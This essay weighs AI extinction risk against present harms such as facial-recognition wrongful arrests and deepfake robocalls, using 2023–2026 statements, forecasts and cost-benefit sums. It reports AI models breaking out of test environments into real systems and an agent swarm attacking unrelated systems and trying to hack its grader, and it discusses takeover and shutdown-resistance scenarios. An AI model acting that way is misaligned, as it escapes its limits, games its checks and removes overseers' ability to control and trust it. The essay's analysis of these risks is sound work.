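# Weighing extinction risk from AI against harms to liberty, fairness and democracy

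## What the dispute is about

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Among people who want more of it, some think its first task is to stop AI from causing human extinction. Others think it is to deal with the harms that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrests, unfair refusals of medical care and faked political messages, and many of them add that talk of extinction hinders this work. The disagreement arises partly because people use "safety", "long-term" and "existential" to mean different things. The slogan "extinction should come first" also combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

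### Extinction and lesser disasters

People who fear extinction usually have loss of control or misuse in mind. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the worry about control as a short argument. People could build, perhaps soon, a machine vastly better than humans at the skills needed to gain power. Unless its makers take great care, the machine may end up with goals that have nothing to do with human welfare. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, which puts humans in its way. Getting an AI's goals to match what people want is the alignment problem, and in Häggström's view nobody yet has a convincing plan for solving it. He grants that the premise about goals is "not literally proven".

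In cases of misuse, the AI does what its user asks, and the user asks for a weapon, such as a new pathogen. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that, with AI, one determined person might manage what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from which humanity could recover, and writers set different thresholds for "very large". Grey and Segerie set theirs at about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people today, and they count people affected, not only people killed. Their examples include AI surveillance that helps a government control hundreds of millions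 of people, so the word "catastrophic" can describe the concerns of either side of the dispute.

Present-day harms are far smaller, but they are already happening, so nobody has to estimate their probability. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after facial recognition software matched his face to the suspect's. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge let the suit go ahead in November 2026, on the ground that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The complaint alleges that the police department's own policy treats a match as only a lead. If so, the detective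 failed at least as badly as the software did. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

The example for fairness is still an allegation. *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026) cites a 2023 lawsuit in which plaintiffs accuse the American insurer UnitedHealth of using an AI model to cut off elderly patients' care in rehabilitation centers and nursing homes. They put the model's error rate at 90%, but that is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed. Very few patients appealed, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower. UnitedHealth has denied that the model makes coverage decisions.

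A clearer example involves democracy. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, though a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Biden won the primary anyway, so the call harmed the voters it misled, and perhaps trust in what candidates seem to say.

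### The statement of 2023

Researchers had argued over these priorities for years before newspapers took much notice. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for six months or longer. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how another group of researchers, who were also trying to reduce AI's risks to society, reacted to the letter. They thought it gave too much attention to speculative dangers and disregarded harms the industry was already responsible for.

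On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside similar risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

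The sentence does not mention discrimination or surveillance, so read literally it does not rank extinction above them. In its press release, the Center called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. The preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces in part, gave the short text a modest purpose, which was to open up discussion because experts found it difficult to voice their gravest concerns.

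Critics cared more about the effect than the wording. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, asked whether the threat was as pressing as the war in Ukraine or climate change. In June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The headline makes the distraction argument, that talk of extinction takes attention, money or political effort from present-day harms. The two reasons under it are mostly about power, and they could hold even if attention were unlimited. In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*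 that the danger of extinction was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

For a while, governments moved closer to the critics' position. AI safety was the focus of international AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, but at the 2025 Paris summit policymakers turned away from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives this shift a qualified welcome, arguing that with resources so limited, officials should spend most of their time on more urgent risks while still learning what the existential threat is.

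### September 2026

The subject returned in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of companies working on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to control how fast automated AI research advances. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission.

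On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. In the X post announcing the resignation, Coxon wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance at above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Grossman misattributes this estimate to Coxon. It is Hubinger's personal judgement, and his post included no calculation to support it.

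On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would fall far short of extinction, but he expected the damage to grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

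Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

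Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed "to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company sells Anthropic data center capacity, wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) also quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who criticized the essay as a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic.

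The distraction argument returned within days. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, linked the executives' warnings to the 2023 statement and noted that they came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, made the same argument on the same day. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, had already warned that people who simply believe the extinction story will miss the risk of economic and social upheaval.

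It is hard to believe that Coxon's alarm is just marketing. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon told reporters that the resignation came two months before any Anthropic equity would have vested. This doesn't answer Lennard, who expressly sets aside what the executives believe and argues that the talk is convenient for them either way. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, finds good reason to think that at least some of the companies are sincere. He objects that each new warning brings in more investors, which has made the frontier companies richer and concentrated power dangerously. One could test Lennard's complaint by checking whether work on present-day harms loses support when extinction is in the news, while Marcus's depends on whether the warnings attract investors.

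### Two communities, and everyone else

Much of the dispute is between two research communities. AI safety, as Häggström describes it, focuses on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and so on existential risk. AI ethics focuses on problems with the technology in use now, such as bias, faked images and recordings, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2022, after a few months in the field, that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who openly sympathizes with the safety side, finds the hostility lopsided, with most of the calls for the other side to step back coming from AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers complain of a closed, homogeneous safety community that attracts too much of the money, while safety researchers complain that their opponents answer arguments with insults.

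Some of the differences are real. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that no one can control. Ethics researchers think the chance of this happening in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. Bristow and colleagues consider this disagreement one of the roots of the conflict because it leads to many others, including how urgent the matter is and how much regulation would be proportionate. They also find a difference in values that would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Work in AI safety tends to be utilitarian, aiming at the good of the greatest number, including future generations, while work in AI ethics gives priority to the people who are worst off or who carry an unfair share of the burden.

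The two camps overlap, and many people belong to neither. Both want stronger regulation, often through the same proposals, and both believe that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously. Both also worry that design flaws built into AI now will be hard to undo later. Those outside the camps include security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and "accelerationists", who want AI built faster. A person's camp does not reliably predict their position on some of the most important issues, such as whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic or whether openly released models are dangerous. Some people also combine views associated with both camps. Marcus presumes that superintelligent machines will come eventually but calls the extinction story a fantasy, and Amodei listed economic disruption alongside loss of control among the dangers of AI. Even the names "safety"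 and "ethics" overlap in meaning. Bristow and colleagues point out that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, is itself a position in ethics, and that biased policing is a matter of safety to the people it affects.

### The questions inside the dispute

The dispute involves several questions, which a person can answer in almost any combination. One is when each harm would occur. If Hubinger is even roughly right, extinction could come within ten years, while discrimination may well outlast the century, so it is unclear why extinction should be called the "long-term" problem. Another is how bad each harm is. This includes how likely and how large it is, and whether multiplying probability by size is a fair way to compare everyone's death with one man's wrongful arrest.

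The dispute is also about who decides. Osorio did not agree to the risk of a false match, and nobody outside the laboratories agreed to a 10% chance of extinction. It is not obvious who has the authority to accept either risk on other people's behalf, or to restrict everyone's use of AI to reduce it.

Whether reducing extinction risk competes with preventing other harms is largely a factual question. Attention to extinction may reduce or increase support for work on present-day harms, and a safety measure may protect or restrict liberty. The last question is how to divide effort, which the other answers do not settle by themselves. Someone who is sure that extinction would be the worst outcome could still conclude that the next million dollars would prevent more harm if spent on stopping wrongful arrests, provided that nobody knows how to spend it usefully on preventing extinction.

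## Whether extinction from AI is a long-term risk

Many of the people who first called extinction the long-term risk thought it was a long way off. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described the AI of the day as nowhere close to superintelligence, although it already caused problems of its own (Baum, 2016). *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) sorted AI experts into two factions. "Presentists" wanted attention to go to AI that existed or soon would, while "futurists" wanted it to go to AI that might transform the world, even if nobody built it for decades or centuries. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, a presentist, compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

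As of late 2026, some forecasters think the danger of extinction from AI could arrive within three years, yet people still call it long-term. They use that term in at least six senses, and whether it is accurate depends on which one they mean.

### What "long-term" can mean

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared existing definitions of near-term and long-term AI issues and found that they did not match. One guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already "grappling with today", but defined long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mostly when AI is much more advanced. If much more advanced AI arrived next spring, the issues it raised would soon fit both definitions.

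Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the distinction with four dimensions. *Capabilities* concerns whether a researcher studies today's AI or something much more advanced. *Impacts* concerns whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future. *Certainty* runs from well-understood problems to speculative ones, and *extremity* concerns whether to give priority to harms on the largest scale. All four are matters of degree. They are not fully independent, since studying the most extreme harms usually requires some speculation. Only capabilities and impacts have much to do with time. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity are better understood as motives for choosing one subject over another.

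"Impacts" covers both when a harm begins and how long it lasts, and a harm that begins tomorrow can last for centuries. When prevention has to start is a separate question. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, note that the Baruch Plan, an early attempt at international control of nuclear weapons, failed in 1946. The first arms control treaty of its kind, on missile defenses, came only in 1972. If controls on AI took as long, work on a danger that might arrive in 2052 would have to start today.

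People also disagree about whether the argument for preventing extinction should count people who do not yet exist. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat this as one of the moral disagreements behind researchers' priorities. But since "longtermism" became a common word, many people also take "long-term" to imply concern for future people.

These confusions have led people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem at that time, which a survey about when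 superhuman AI will arrive cannot settle.

Earlier writers who tried to reconcile the two sides had kept the categories of near-term and long-term AI and looked for common ground. Baum proposed that everyone who cares about AI's effects on society, whichever kind of AI they study, should unite against those who develop AI for its intellectual interest. He advised this alliance to emphasize near-term AI much of the time, because researchers and officials care more about it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that policies and collaborations formed now could significantly affect the long term, and that people working on immediate problems could use forecasts from those who study long-term AI. Baum (2020) examined the period between the near and long term in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*.

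All of this is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Someone who calls a problem "medium-term" still has to say whether they mean the technology, the harm or its effects. Baum's realignment also has no obvious place for companies that build AI mainly for money, and those companies matter most in 2026.

### Sorting four harms

The table below applies the six meanings to extinction and to three harms that people usually call short-term. The entries are rough, and some depend on forecasts discussed later.

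| | Extinction | Biased hiring software | Mass surveillance | Erosion of elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm happens | Forecasts range from a few years to never | Already | Already | Deceptions already; loss of self-government later, if at all |
| When prevention must start | Before anyone builds or releases the dangerous system | Now, though employers and courts can correct some of it afterwards | Preferably before a state has the equipment | While voters can still remove a government |
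| How long the effects last | For ever | Years, or generations if inequality hardens | As long as the equipment and the habits survive | Anything from one election to decades |
| Whether the case for acting needs future people | Only if the danger is more than a lifetime away | No | No | No |
| How speculative the harm is | Very | Hardly | Hardly | The incidents are certain, their effect on results is not |
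| How advanced the AI must be | Beyond today's, on most accounts | Simple software is enough | Today's is enough | Today's is enough |

If "long-term" means long-lasting, surveillance may belong with extinction, and biased hiring might too. If it means "not yet happening", extinction belongs with the complete loss of self-government, but not with a faked phone call from a candidate, which has already happened. Ranking the risks by how soon they must be prevented puts extinction first, which reverses the usual order. A company can withdraw its hiring software and compensate the people it rejected, but nobody can remedy extinction, so it has the strictest deadline for prevention, even if nobody knows the date.

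Only the last two rows clearly separate extinction from all the other harms. It is more speculative, and it probably requires more advanced AI, though extinction through misuse may not, since a model could help someone make a pathogen without being able to outwit humanity. Both differences are good reasons to treat extinction differently, but neither is about time. A critic who says "long-term" but means "speculative" may have a reasonable point but is using the wrong word.

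### A danger to people now alive

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022) that a person need not be a longtermist to put extinction first, though many people assume otherwise. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. They often began their case for AI safety by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as about themselves.

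Alexander thought they could skip this step. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that timeline, he wrote, AI with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know". Practically every moral view gives weight to the deaths of people now alive, so a person can want to prevent extinction without having any opinion about the distant future.

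This argument is good but limited. It depends on when extinction could happen, since a danger that could not arrive before 2300 would threaten nobody now living. It also shows only that other moral views count extinction as a great harm, and those views might still rank it below something else.

Alexander gives an example of when longtermism would change the ranking. Suppose someone could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a war that has a 1% chance of killing all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each choice is worth 100 million lives, and a person who counts only the living has no reason to prefer one. A longtermist would prevent the war, because of everyone who would otherwise never be born. Alexander doubts that such choices come up much in practice. He reckons that cutting the risk of apocalypse by one in a million is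 worth about 7,000 lives, which effective charities could save for $30 million. He thinks the same money, spent well against extinction, would cut the risk by much more than one in a million. His argument depends on this claim, but he does not show that it is true.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, replied in the comments that any agreement between the two views is fragile. If AI progress slowed for ten years, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might lose interest. Others might decide that aligned AI could give them extremely long and happy lives, and want it sooner. The second point is more damaging for Alexander, because a seventy-year-old who cares only about people now alive could accept a sizeable risk of extinction for a good chance of another fifty years. A longtermist would usually refuse, because a delay of a few decades matters little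 compared with losing the whole future. Longtermism can therefore affect how much risk a person is willing to take, even if the danger is near.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Alexander relied on estimates that Cotra released in 2020, and many forecasts have since moved to earlier dates. Some forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, others are about whether people will lose control of it, and very few are about human extinction.

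Ability is the easiest to measure. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on largely software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, it would grow tenfold, from 27 hours to nearly seven working weeks.

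Models are weaker on tasks where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR has also tried to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly. This estimate and the time horizons matter here because most people who expect disaster soon expect it to come through AI that automates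 AI research, though neither is a forecast of extinction.

Researchers disagree about how fast that would go. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems improve AI research using a fixed stock of chips, the resulting systems improve it further, and ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

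All of these numbers are about capabilities. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo immediately corrected him. He expects people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, but he does not think everyone will probably be dead by then.

Paul Christiano's forecast is also about control. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions on Earth, and people are as helpless to stop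 them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. If development goes as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip". In a later interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but his definition includes takeovers in which nobody dies. The headlines were mostly about a different remark, which Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely single cause of death can have a probability well below one half. An accident could also kill most of the audience without killing everyone on Earth.

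Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is the only one here about extinction itself. He called the current risk low, as Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, and was describing the danger without proper safeguards. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, several times the chance that a forty-year-old in a rich country will die of any cause in a given year. If Hubinger is right, the risk is alarming even without considering distant generations. Deriving his figure from METR's measurements or Christiano's even odds would also require an estimate of how likely a takeover is to kill everyone.

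Erdil's later date, 2040, is weak support for calling the risk long-term. It is fourteen years away, most adults alive today can expect to see it, and governments have climate targets for 2050. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree partly about the date and partly about how powerful AIs will treat people. These questions are separate, so a forecaster could expect full automation next year and still think extinction very unlikely.

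### Reasons to keep the label

Some critics of the extinction debate would object that this takes the forecasts too seriously. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated decisions, published a position paper titled *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks exist but object to what they call longtermist abstractions, in which they find three faults.

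One is technological determinism. People suppose that superintelligence might arrive, then treat its arrival as a fact, and then ask only how to align it rather than whether anyone should build it. Loi and colleagues cite Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. The criticism fits his statement well, but it fits the forecasts of late 2026 less well, because the most alarming ones are conditional. Christiano's coin flip assumes that development continues as fast as possible, and Kokotajlo expects a loss of control unless companies slow down. Both are trying to persuade people to choose differently.

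Loi and colleagues also complain of false precision. The probability that a coin lands heads comes from repeated trials, whereas the probability of superintelligence by 2030 comes from asking people what they think. Multiplying such a guess by an almost infinite number of future lives produces an enormous figure that looks precise. They are right that these probabilities are guesses, including Hubinger's. The multiplication is a problem for what MacAskill calls "strong" longtermism, the view that future generations are *the* key moral priority, but Alexander's argument doesn't use it. Their remaining complaint is that these methods look neutral but leave out dignity and rights, which are hard to put into numbers. That objection is about how people rank harms, and it would apply equally if extinction were expected next year.

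Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argues that the preoccupation with extinction grew out of an ideology in which present suffering looks trivial compared with the trillions of people who might live later. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace that ideology back to eugenics. Baum's much more sympathetic description of the futurists supports part of this account. He found that one root of the movement was an ethical concern for the far future, which could make racial bias in criminal sentencing look like a minor issue. So "long-term" fairly describes why some of these people entered the field.

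Longtermists' concern about extinction from AI does not imply that the danger is far away. Assessing a risk means estimating how likely a harm is, when it might come and how bad it would be. People's motives are poor evidence on these questions, because a longtermist and a frightened parent can be equally right or wrong about what AI will do in 2029. Motives are good evidence about the politics of a risk, which concerns who benefits when people discuss it and which policies they use it to justify. For example, a citizen can use longtermists' motives to predict what they might do with power if the interests of present and future people ever conflicted.

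The separation is never complete, since somebody has to choose which risks to assess, and a long debate about runaway AI already gives its experts influence. Torres could fairly reply that calling the assessment "objective" hides this choice. But assessing other risks too and letting more people do it would address that problem, while changing the date at which extinction is expected would not.

The best reason for keeping the label "long-term" is that AI forecasts have a poor record. Early researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think like humans before long, and when this failed to happen, the field went into a slump known as an AI winter. More recent forecasts have also shifted. In 2021, Stix and Maas wrote that a number of AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence within five decades. In November 2026, Patel expected AI as good as the best human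 experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Three months earlier, Patel had thought it was at least most of a decade away, and an estimate that can move by several years that quickly is a bad basis for a law.

This is a strong reason not to trust a particular date. However, "long-term" is a forecast too. Someone who believes that nobody can predict when dangerous AI will arrive has no grounds for saying that it will be late, and should call the risk uncertain. A skeptic might expect AI to keep arriving later than predicted, as it mostly did in the past, but recent corrections have mostly moved the expected dates earlier, and the early researchers had no measurements like METR's. Events will not settle the matter quickly either. Christiano gave a probability, so his forecast could still be sound if no takeover has happened by the end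 of 2029.

Some precautions are worth taking no matter how near or distant the risk of extinction from AI is. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts responded to the alarm of September 2026 by asking for tighter oversight because of incidents already on record. People can want the break-ins by AI agents that summer investigated without believing in superintelligence.

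### Present-day harms that last

The word "short-term" is also misleading. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers who confuse AI's capabilities with its impacts will neglect the long-term effects of AI already in use. They ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that need large amounts of personal data might be changing people's expectations of privacy.

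Hiring software shows how this could happen. Suppose a company trains a program on its past hires, most of whom were men, and the program marks women down. The next group of hires will also be mostly men, and the company may use their records to train the next version. The women it rejected have less experience to show other employers, who may have bought the same program. A study of any single year's rejections would miss how the harm builds up over the years.

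A government may install cameras and face recognition to catch thieves, and a later government could then use them to catch protesters. Stix and Maas expect effects such as surveillance and job automation to become more disruptive as AI improves, and note that near-term problems can leave society more vulnerable to advanced AI later. Loi and colleagues describe one way this might happen, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, a weakened democracy cannot coordinate with others, and the lack of coordination leaves everyone unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but they don't estimate how likely either is. They also say that the claim of bias against such complicated routes needs empirical research.

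Not every present-day harm lasts. Baum thought it possible that current cases of racial bias would have little effect on the distant future, and some harms end when people object. Stix and Maas mention an algorithm Britain used in selecting visa applicants, where public criticism led to a change of policy. This depended on critics who were free to speak and officials who had to listen. A state that uses surveillance to silence its critics removes the people who would have made it stop, and in the extreme case the result is a tyranny that nobody can end.

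## The case for putting extinction first

The argument for giving extinction priority is short enough to set out in full:

1. Human extinction would be a larger loss than any other harm AI could plausibly cause.
2. Nobody could reverse it or make up for it.
3. The probability that AI will cause it is not negligible.
4. People can lower that probability by trying.
5. Therefore, preventing extinction should come first.

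The second premise matters because people usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. Flying became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers then changed the next airplane, but after extinction no one would be left to investigate.

The premises show only that preventing extinction deserves serious effort. Putting it first also requires that the next dollar do more good there than anywhere else, a premise that people who make the argument often leave out.

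### The calculation

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A measure is worth the expected harm it removes, and dividing by its cost makes it possible to compare one measure with another:

value per dollar = (fall in probability × size of loss) ÷ cost

The formula contains the *fall* in probability, so a huge risk that nobody can change contributes nothing.

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If a measure cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, say from 5% to 4%, it would save 0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million lives in expectation, roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. That figure is an average over a 1% chance that the measure saves everyone and a 99% chance that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

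Governments already do sums like this for road barriers and air pollution. American agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. If a thousand people would each pay $13,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024. With a round $13 million, 340 million Americans and a cut of 0.1 percentage point in the risk of extinction, the benefit is

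$13 million × 340 million × 0.001 ≈ $4.4 trillion,

or about a seventh of what the US economy produces in a year. This leaves out everyone who lives outside the United States.

The method works less well for bigger changes. By the same arithmetic, a cut of ten percentage points would be worth $1.3 million to each American, which is more than most Americans have. But 0.1 percentage point is the size of risk the method was designed for.

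On the same numbers, the missing premise makes a large difference. A program that costs $1 billion passes the American test if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 4.4 million. That test is very easy to pass because it allows $13 million per life saved, while the best global health charities save a life for roughly $4,300, on the figures Alexander used in 2022. If those charities could absorb another $1 billion at that price, they would save about 230,000 people, and the program against extinction would have to cut the risk by one in 35,000 to do as well. To come first, then, the program must reduce the risk by more than a hundred times as much as it must to be worth paying for, even when both calculations count only people now alive. A program could therefore be worth paying for without coming first.

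### What future generations add

Far more lives are at stake if future people count as much as present ones. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with as many people as now and lives of eighty years, around 100 trillion people would live in that time. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then save a trillion lives in expectation, about 12,000 times the figure for people now alive.

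Counting future people also changes which disasters matter most. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. Someone who counts only people now alive has to disagree, because for them the second war is only about 1% worse than the first. They should put nearly as much effort into preventing a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone as into preventing extinction. Their argument is therefore against mass death in general, and extinction stands out only as the largest case.

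Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do, even without counting the distant future. They also think a democracy should not rely on the longtermist argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for a slightly better chance of human survival, and voters have not agreed to that. In their view, a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would be acceptable to voters and would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one.

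The "almost" covers measures such as refuges, where a few people could survive a disaster and start again. A refuge does little for the billions outside it, so it fails a test that counts only present lives, though to a longtermist it could be one of the best uses of money. Ordinary analysis also discounts the future. At 2% a year, a life saved five hundred years from now has about a twenty-thousandth of the weight of a life saved today.

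The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI over the coming decade is at least that large. Across a wide range of assumptions, his models support spending at least 1% of national income each year to reduce that danger, even without giving any weight to future generations, as long as the spending is reasonably effective.

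### How likely researchers think it is

The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from surveys. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". He adds that most were academics with no company affiliation, which counts against the theory that the fear is a sales pitch. In the same survey, 72% of respondents wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

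The question behind the 10% covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so some respondents may have been thinking of a world in which humans survive but have no control over it. The question also sets no deadline. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of disaster in the year 2400 could answer 10%, even though that disaster would kill nobody now alive. Multiplying the 10% by 8.2 billion therefore wrongly treats it as the chance that everyone now alive will die.

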